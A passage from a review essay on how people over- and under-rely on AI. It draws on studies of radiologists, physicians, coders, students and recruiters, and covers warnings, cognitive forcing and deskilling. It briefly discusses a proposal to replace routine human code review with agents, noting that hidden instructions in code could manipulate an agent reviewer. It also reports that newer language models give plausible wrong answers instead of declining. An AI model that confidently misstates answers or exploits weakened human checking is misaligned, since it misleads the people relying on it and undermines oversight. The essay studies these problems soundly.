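Detailed evidence of underreliance comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. They could still contribute, because their assessments improved when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

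To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(initial odds)

The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. Someone who used the information correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. For the radiologists, the estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

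Suppose a radiologist initially puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI supplies independent evidence that is ten times more likely if the condition is present than if it is absent. The correct estimate is then 71%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights would put it at about 35%.

"Underreliance" only partly describes what happened. Underweighting the AI's estimate would, by itself, just have reduced the AI's benefit. But the radiologists also treated that estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who suspects a shadow, then learns that the AI flagged it too, may count the same evidence twice. Assistance improved assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when the AI was uncertain.

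Other recent studies also find that doctors gain less from AI than they could:

- *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a July 2026 experiment, again found people giving AI advice too little weight, although the AI was often more accurate than they were.
- *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group.
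- In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians with a model's standard advice were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without. The confidence interval ran from 1.8 points worse to 11.8 better.
- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions sharply reduced the gain.

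The 2024 trial doesn't show why the physicians gained so little. They may have rejected the model's right answers, or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the mammogram experiment described earlier, where wrong suggestions badly misled 27 radiologists. Doctors can also rely too little on AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes dismiss its valid findings. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2025), he and Eric Topol called for AI and radiologists to have clearly separate roles.

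Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists as their hospitals introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs on scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. Death rates among patients stayed roughly the same, while the number of these scans the average radiologist read each month nearly doubled.

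Radiologists would behave this way if they had learned that the alarms were usually right, but also if they had stopped examining them, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. Stable death rates are reassuring but can miss some harm, because a wrongly accepted alarm could lead to unnecessary blood thinners without killing anyone.

### The argument for ending routine human code review

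In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and the author of a change often waits more than a day for comments. The paper also argues that agents can now find defects, enforce style and explain changes to colleagues more cheaply than human reviewers, and that human review of agent-written code becomes a formality because the reviewer sees plausible code that passes its tests and approves it.

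Under the proposal, an independent agent would review each change. People would step in when an agent reported uncertainty or a change crossed a set risk threshold. They would still approve high-risk changes, new system designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

The paper contains no new experiment. Its main evidence of agents' ability is SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The best agents went from solving about 1.7% of these problems to more than 70% by late 2025. This shows that agents can fix a reported problem well enough to pass a project's tests, but a reviewer has to notice defects that nobody has reported. Monperrus also cites studies of code review in which models' comments were comparable to those of trained reviewers on many examples.

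The evidence against human reviewers is older. Monperrus cites a 2015 Microsoft paper to support the claims that reviews rarely catch deep defects and that people approve code written by agents without careful review. The paper predates these agents, so Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands better supports the second claim, although it tested approval prompts rather than code review.

Agents have improved since 2025, so the case for their ability is probably stronger now than it was in the paper. The case still lacks a comparison of how many serious defects reach users with and without human review. Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may overlook the kinds of fault it tends to write, and that hidden instructions in the code could manipulate it. One suggested safeguard is to approve a change only if several different models agree.

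Some users may already supervise agents as Monperrus recommends. Experienced Claude Code users turn on auto-approve more often than beginners but also interrupt more, which is consistent with moving from approving each step to intervening when needed. This is a better use of attention than reading hundreds of harmless requests for someone who has learned where an agent goes wrong, but it works only if they notice when to intervene.

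### What average accuracy leaves out

An AI can make fewer errors than a person and still do more damage. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases, at an average cost of $5,000 per error, and a person errs in 3%, at an average cost of $500. The AI's errors then cost an average of $50 per case, and the person's cost $15. For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure reliance by what people gain or lose.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should assess X-rays for one type of lung abnormality, given the price of radiologists' time. The answer depended on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Below $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone, but at a high enough cost, people should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

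Such calculations need a reliable estimate of the worst errors, which ordinary testing may not provide. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test of 500 cases has a 95% chance of containing none. Users may also become less watchful as a system improves, a worry that one participant raised in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts.

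Average accuracy also doesn't show whether different people make the same mistakes. If two doctors each misdiagnose 5% of patients independently, both will be wrong about the same patient only 0.25% of the time. If both accept the answers of a model that is wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong about the same 5% of patients, and a second opinion won't catch any of those errors.

Independent human judgment is valuable even where the AI is better on average. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Groups that combined the two were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of error. This benefit is lost if a doctor has already adopted the model's answer.

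Another difficulty is that a user with a new kind of question often can't tell afterwards whether they or the AI was better, as researchers can in experiments where they know the right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI. That problem also weakens the case for alarm, since many experiments on overreliance plant far more errors than a useful tool would make.

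### Who answers for a mistake

A policy of relying on AI can give good results on average and still be bad for the person responsible for the work. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who worked with AI in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors kept the final say over diagnoses, but in the banks, automated systems approved or refused loans and staff had to explain the decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because workers answer for decisions they no longer make.

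Someone accountable for a decision has reasons to check the AI's answer that don't depend on how accurate the AI is. A loan officer needs to understand a refusal well enough to explain it, and a lawyer can't defend an invented citation by pointing out that the tool is usually right. But being accountable doesn't make someone good at checking. A radiologist who overrules the AI's correct answers harms patients, even if the law requires a doctor's signature.

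The distinction between a bad outcome and a bad rule survives these objections, because a good rule can account for costly errors, shared mistakes and the duty to explain. The evidence also supports the claim that some systems outperform many of the people who check them, at least on well-defined tasks such as reading X-rays for particular conditions, but it does not show that people can safely stop checking in general. Checking everything wastes much of the gain, which is a reason to check selectively, but the experiments give little sign that people can pick out the wrong answers without feedback or real skill at the task.

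## Whether people fail to check because of belief or effort

If people accept wrong answers because they expect too much of AI, correcting that expectation should make them check more, even if checking is still just as slow. If they accept wrong answers to save effort, making checks easier or compulsory should work, whatever they think of the system. Under the cost-benefit rule, a warning raises the perceived chance of an error, while a better interface reduces the effort of looking for one.

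Most experiments on these remedies count how many wrong answers people accept, and few observe whether people check the answers. But people can reject a wrong answer without checking it because they are suspicious of AI answers in general, and that suspicion also leads them to reject right answers.

### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice applies equally to every answer, it doesn't help users choose which ones to check. An assistant that marks particular answers as uncertain could help more, provided those answers are more likely to be wrong.

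*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers reworded half the answers, chosen at random, to express doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like..."). A hedge therefore did not indicate whether an answer was right.

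The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| Wording of the hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.9% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges made people less likely to follow answers, whether right or wrong. They also led to more checking. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Searching took the same effort in both cases, so this is good evidence that beliefs affect checking.

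The effect was small compared with that of having any answer on the screen. People without AI searched for 92.9% of the questions, while people who saw only unhedged answers searched for 19.1%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because someone with no answer has to search or guess, but it also fits the effort explanation, since most people didn't search when they could finish without it. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% of those who saw only unhedged answers and 47.8% of those who saw first-person hedges. First-person hedges recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

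Random hedges improved results here partly because the AI was wrong so often. With the impersonal wording, people's accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points when the AI was right and rose by about 15 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, random impersonal hedges would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 70%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a standing disclaimer on an accurate system would make people's answers worse if they took it seriously and still didn't check.

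Of the 186 participants who saw the hedges, 102 understood them as intended and thought the system was having trouble with that particular question. A few suspected that the hedges were there to protect the system from blame, which is also an easy reason to dismiss a disclaimer. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

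### Training people to be critical

Training could correct beliefs more thoroughly than a line of text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

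The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did as well as the other group on those three, they were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. They missed many errors but often reached the right diagnosis despite bad advice.

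The trial shows that trained doctors can still rely too much on AI. It had no untrained group, so it can't show that training is useless. It also doesn't compare doctors with and without AI, because the control group had ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the summary of a talk, incorrectly describes that group as unassisted. Part of the gap between the groups comes from the good advice the other doctors didn't get.

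Training gave better results in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), in which students attended an AI literacy workshop and used a language model for a science task. The workshop clearly changed how they managed their use of the model, but it barely changed what they said about their attitudes, confidence and knowledge. Their self-ratings didn't predict how they behaved or how well they did. If the workshop had worked by lowering students' expectations of AI, their stated attitudes should have shifted too. It may instead have taught them a routine for questioning answers, which would make checking take less effort. But the questionnaires may have been too crude to detect a change in belief.

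In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people normally do, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern. According to WBUR's summary of the research (2026), people with more technical knowledge of AI tended to be more confident about their own performance but less able to assess it.

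This finding suggests that users may see no reason to check a chatbot's answers, even if they have a modest opinion of it, because they think they would have noticed anything wrong. Warnings about AI don't address this belief. The link with technical knowledge is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

### The survey of knowledge workers

The same difficulty affects the best-known survey on the subject. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, how they used AI at work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the survey as finding that greater confidence in AI was associated with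 less effort on critical thinking, and greater confidence in one's own abilities with more scrutiny.

The belief explanation predicts this result, but the survey can't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. Thinking less could instead keep their confidence high, because people who rarely check find few errors. The task could also explain both, since people may be confident in AI on routine work that needs little thought. Self-confident workers may also be more skilled, which would make their checks quicker and more likely to succeed. In that case the survey would support the effort explanation just as well. Workers who report thinking less may also only be describing how the work felt.

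### Making people think before they accept

Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to Communications of the ACM. Cognitive forcing makes some of that effort unavoidable.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and, to cut carbohydrates, chose one ingredient to replace and a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs made people click a button to see the suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait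 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two designs.

The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Ordinary designs | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong. People followed the AI's choice of ingredient to replace in 48% of those cases, compared with 64% without these designs. But accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people using forcing designs did about 5 percentage points worse on the meals the AI got right, which offset most of the gain. When the researchers counted both the ingredient replaced and its substitute, the drop in overreliance was not statistically significant.

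Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference compared with giving an explanation alone. In this experiment, a small amount of compulsory effort had more effect than a message about the AI's reliability. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of effort and belief. Someone who has already chosen an ingredient can compare it with the AI's choice with almost no effort, but a disagreement also gives them a reason to doubt the AI.

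The ratings only partly support forcing's reputation for annoying users. People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also reported slightly less trust in the forcing designs and slightly less desire to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across designs, people who did better on the meals the AI got wrong tended to like and trust the system less. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction could therefore choose the ones with which users miss the most AI errors.

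Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among low scorers, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. People can wait or enter an answer, as forcing requires, without thinking hard about it.

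Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance in two studies. One had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network, and the other had 210 people correct spelling and grammar. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among people with a low need for cognition.

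Ghosh and colleagues tried forcing people to think about longer pieces of work before judging them. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging each draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

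No forcing design produced significantly less overreliance than the control version. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but these questions performed significantly better only than the what-if questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered assumption questions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. Answering the questions may have used up people's attention without leading them to the planted error. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them had the highest overreliance rate.

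The maze experiments, in which higher pay reduced overreliance, are a cleaner test of the effort explanation. But people may not know how much effort AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 20% of a set of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but the actual rate was 38%. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. So people may use AI because they wrongly believe it is easier.

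### Signals that show where to look

A general warning leaves users to find the error themselves. Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer shows them where to look, so it changes both what they believe about those parts and how long a check takes. *I'm Not Sure, But…* cites two experiments that tested highlighting, one with code suggestions and one with search results, and says they support the approach, particularly when the system estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

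Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the doctors' trial. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

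This is among the more encouraging results because these doctors were already trained and still benefited from help at the moment of decision. It doesn't settle whether belief or effort was the problem, because Qazi and colleagues didn't test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. The figure addresses doctors' general expectations, while the traffic light also saves them the work of deciding which cases to examine.

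The traffic light is also a second opinion from other AI models, so it helps only when those models don't make the same mistake. Other models can probably spot many errors that a researcher has planted in one model's answer. But if all the models got a case wrong in the same way, the light could be green and falsely reassure the doctor.

### How one cause strengthens another

Interventions that target belief and those that target effort both reduce overreliance somewhat, but neither reliably makes people as accurate on the questions AI gets wrong as they would be without it. One possible reason is that the causes reinforce one another, so removing one leaves the others in place.

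In the earlier example, a user knew that a tool was wrong 10% of the time. They made a 3-minute check because it found 70% of errors, each of which would have wasted an hour, and so saved 4.2 minutes on average. Suppose a deadline now doubles the value of every minute, so that the 3 minutes spent checking are worth as much as 6 minutes were before, and the user starts skipping the check. They no longer see most of the tool's errors, so they come to believe that only 5% of its answers are wrong. After months without practice, they also find only 40% of errors when they do check.

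The deadline then passes, and a check costs 3 minutes again. The table shows what would happen under different remedies.

| Remedy | Saving the user expects from a check | Cost of a check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 minutes | 3 minutes | Skips |
| Correct the user's belief | 2.4 minutes | 3 minutes | Skips |
| Restore the user's skill | 2.1 minutes | 3 minutes | Skips |
| Halve the time a check takes | 1.2 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Skips |
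| Correct the belief and halve the time | 2.4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Checks |

Researchers who tested these remedies one at a time would find that none worked. They could wrongly conclude that neither belief nor effort mattered, when changing both together would have restored checking.

The hedging experiment supports the link from belief to checking. The evidence for the link from deadlines is weaker, because Shaw and Nave's time limit barely changed how often people followed wrong answers. Researchers seem to assume that a good record builds belief. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled 27 radiologists began with ten mammograms on which the AI was always right, to establish its credibility. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped this stage, so it can't show how much the stage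 contributed to the later errors.

### A simulated population

Other people can also influence whether someone checks. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation of 400 people who each faced 100 tasks. On each task, a simulated person solved it alone, accepted an AI's answer unchecked, or checked the answer, and then updated their trust in the AI. Checking showed them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gave them a less reliable and overly favourable impression.

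In the version with social influence, the value of accepting an answer unchecked was

trust in the AI − cost of using it + *s* × share of contacts who accepted unchecked last time

where *s* is the strength of the influence. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of tasks on which people checked the answer from 29% to 0.2%. Sharing experiences, by contrast, made people's trust in the AI more alike but did not increase overreliance on average. The decline came from seeing others skip checks.

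Biswas then set *s* at 0.3 and compared three remedies. "Regret" is how much worse people did than if they had always made the best choice.

| Change to the simulation | Tasks on which people checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| People see others checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Influence of unchecked use cut by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking cut by 75% | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than only making checks easier. If that holds for real workplaces, a team that praises colleagues for finding errors might achieve more than one that buys a better interface. But the comparison depends heavily on the settings Biswas chose. Biswas made the influence of visible checking more than three times as strong as that of unchecked use, and notes that weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. In a separate test under these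 conditions, the effort of checking mattered more than any other setting tested.

These figures are simulated, and real people may not copy their colleagues the way the formula assumes. The simulation shows that checking could collapse in a group even if the AI gets no worse and nobody becomes less able to check. Biswas presents the results as hypotheses to test, for example by varying whether workers can see colleagues verify AI answers and measuring how often they then verify answers themselves.

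### Skills that fade and skills that never form

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations, and compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

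This fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use, and it suggests that the loss can begin within months, even among experienced doctors. But the study was observational, and differences between the patients or other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors found growths on their own, not how well they noticed when the AI had missed one, though the two skills probably overlap because a doctor has to see a growth to know that the AI missed it.

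People can also be unable to check because they never learned how. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code and then added features to it without the agent.

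Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot group but understood their code much less. They did slightly better when adding features, because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of that code, the agent group did worse. The experiment assigned students to tools at random, so it is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. It doesn't show that the students lost any skill they already had, and it tested whether they understood the code rather than whether they could find errors in it.

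When students used the agent, their background knowledge no longer predicted how good the first version of the page was, but it still predicted how well they understood the page. An employer or teacher who sees only the finished work would therefore struggle to tell which students could review it.

How students reviewed the agent's changes may also matter. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt. But these groups are tiny, and the first group also knew more to begin with. Even that group understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group, so reading an agent's code closely may not fully replace writing it.

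Many of these students knew about the trade-off. The agent group rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group did, yet they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. One admitted to rarely reviewing its changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". A warning would not have told this student anything new. An easier check might have helped at the time, but Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that it would become less useful if the student understood less and less of the code.

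## Whether better systems leave fewer errors uncaught

If people who rely on AI check less often and lose some of their ability to check, more accurate systems could still protect them by making fewer mistakes. But people also tend to catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. The number that get through is

uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of outputs, e is the share of them that are wrong, and d is the share of those errors that people catch. Here d counts errors in outputs that nobody checked, so it falls when people skip checks as well as when their checks fail.

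| | Outputs | Error rate | Errors caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Better system | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Better system, used ten times as much | 10,000 | 2% | 30% | 140 |

In the last row, the risk of an uncaught error in any one output falls from 2% to 1.4%, but the total number of uncaught errors rises sevenfold. Someone who asks a single question is safer, but a court or hospital that has to deal with all the errors is worse off unless the benefit of the extra output outweighs the harm from the errors. Increases this large do happen, as with the developer in Ferris and Bonilla's example.

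Even if people catch no errors, the share of outputs with an uncaught error can't exceed the error rate, e. The old system left uncaught errors in 2% of its outputs, so any system with an error rate below 2% leaves them in a smaller share, even if nobody checks it. A smaller improvement can leave more errors uncaught than before if people check less carefully. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, people must still catch 60% of the errors to do as well as they did with the old system. If they catch only half, 2.5% of outputs will have an uncaught error.

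Pessimists think d often falls this far. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay written with the help of AI models, Stein argues that greater reliability can make matters worse, because people learn from repeated success that they don't need to check. Stein's example of satellite navigation is more hopeful. Some early users followed wrong directions into lakes, but the maps improved and people learned when to question them.

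### Steady machines and rare targets

The first experimental evidence that steady automation makes people less attentive came from a flight simulator. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

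This comparison is between steady and changing performance, so it is more direct evidence that consistency makes people less watchful than that high accuracy does. The effect also depended on having other work to do. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Like the people who had other work, most AI users check answers while trying to finish something else. A full-time reviewer might do better, but the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as people could keep an effective watch in the experiments Bainbridge cited.

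Habits formed with one system can also carry over to the next. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system based their trust in other systems on it, even though those systems might be less capable. They describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot shortly before its first fatal US crash. He admitted to missing exits because of emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended way to use the system.

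Rare errors are harder to catch, even for people who are looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, similar to luggage scans, for tools. People missed a larger share of the tools when fewer images contained one. The last column below applies these miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 images |
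|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The share of targets that people missed was more than four times as high when targets were rarest, but there were so few targets that the number missed still fell by more than 90%. The number of images would have to grow almost twelvefold before people missed 35 targets again. On these figures, the low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit of a more accurate system but leaves most of it.

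The effect also occurs among experts. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists later read the same cases in a set where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

Detection could fall more steeply when people check AI output than it did in these searches. The participants looked at every image and knew what they were looking for, while someone using a chatbot can stop checking altogether and may not know what form an error would take. However, Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, brought detection back up. This suggests that an employer could keep reviewers alert by planting errors for them to find, without making the system any worse.

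### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions even if people behave rationally. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI gives a recruiter a signal about whether each candidate is strong. The recruiter can follow the signal without effort, or make an effort of size C that always reveals the right answer. If a correct decision has a value of 1, the effort is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong about that candidate is greater than C. A more precise AI gives clearer signals, so checking seems worthwhile for fewer candidates.

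The table works through the model with C = 0.1 and equal numbers of strong and weak candidates.

| AI's error rate alone | Candidates the recruiter examines | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, more errors get through, because the recruiter examines only half as many candidates. Further improvement in the AI lowers the final error rate again. The recruiter is better off at every step, because the loss that matters to the recruiter includes effort as well as mistakes. Between the second and third rows, that loss falls from 9.0 to 5.6 per 100 candidates. An employer who cares only about mistakes would be worse off over the same step. Dell'Acqua kept the mathematics simple by assuming that human effort is infallible,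 so the model makes it look more reliable than it is.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. The applications came from an international survey of adults that had measured their mathematical skills, so there was a right answer about who was good enough. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received advice from an AI and read in the instructions whether it was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters could click to reveal parts of an application and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main analysis covers the other 32.

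| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters followed the better systems more often, as the model predicts. The difference in time is the clearest result, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so they had not stopped paying attention. Those with the 75% system spent about 50% longer, but did not reveal significantly more of each application.

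The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. They were right 1 percentage point more often than recruiters with the 85% system, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two systems had the same effect (p = 0.52). Their advantage was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also rewarded confidence in correct answers. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

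Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The instructions also described the 85% system as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% system as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so this wording, and not just the stated accuracy, could have caused part of the effect. Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% system would have done 11 points better by accepting all its advice.

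The experiment's main limitation here is that it doesn't measure d, because Dell'Acqua did not separate how often recruiters followed wrong advice from how often they followed right advice. The 53% figure is also puzzling, because recruiters who never saw the advice of a 75% accurate system would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

The 75% system raised accuracy by about 3 points among recruiters who reported considerable experience and hardly at all among the rest. But the near-perfect system raised it by only 11 points among experienced recruiters, compared with 17 among the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters' habit of thinking independently, which helps when the AI is often wrong and does harm when it is almost always right.

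### From no answer to a wrong answer

All of this assumes that better systems make the same kinds of errors, just fewer. But the way language models respond to questions they can't answer correctly has also changed, which affects how easily people notice the models' failures.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 by OpenAI, Meta and the research project BigScience. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers sorted responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning the model refused, evaded the question or produced something that was not an answer. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were right more often. But later models tended to give a plausible wrong answer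 where early models had often avoided the question, and GPT-4 almost never avoided one.

These models generally didn't avoid harder questions more often, though a useful model would. Zhou and colleagues think training was partly responsible, because developers had usually penalised hedged or uncertain answers.

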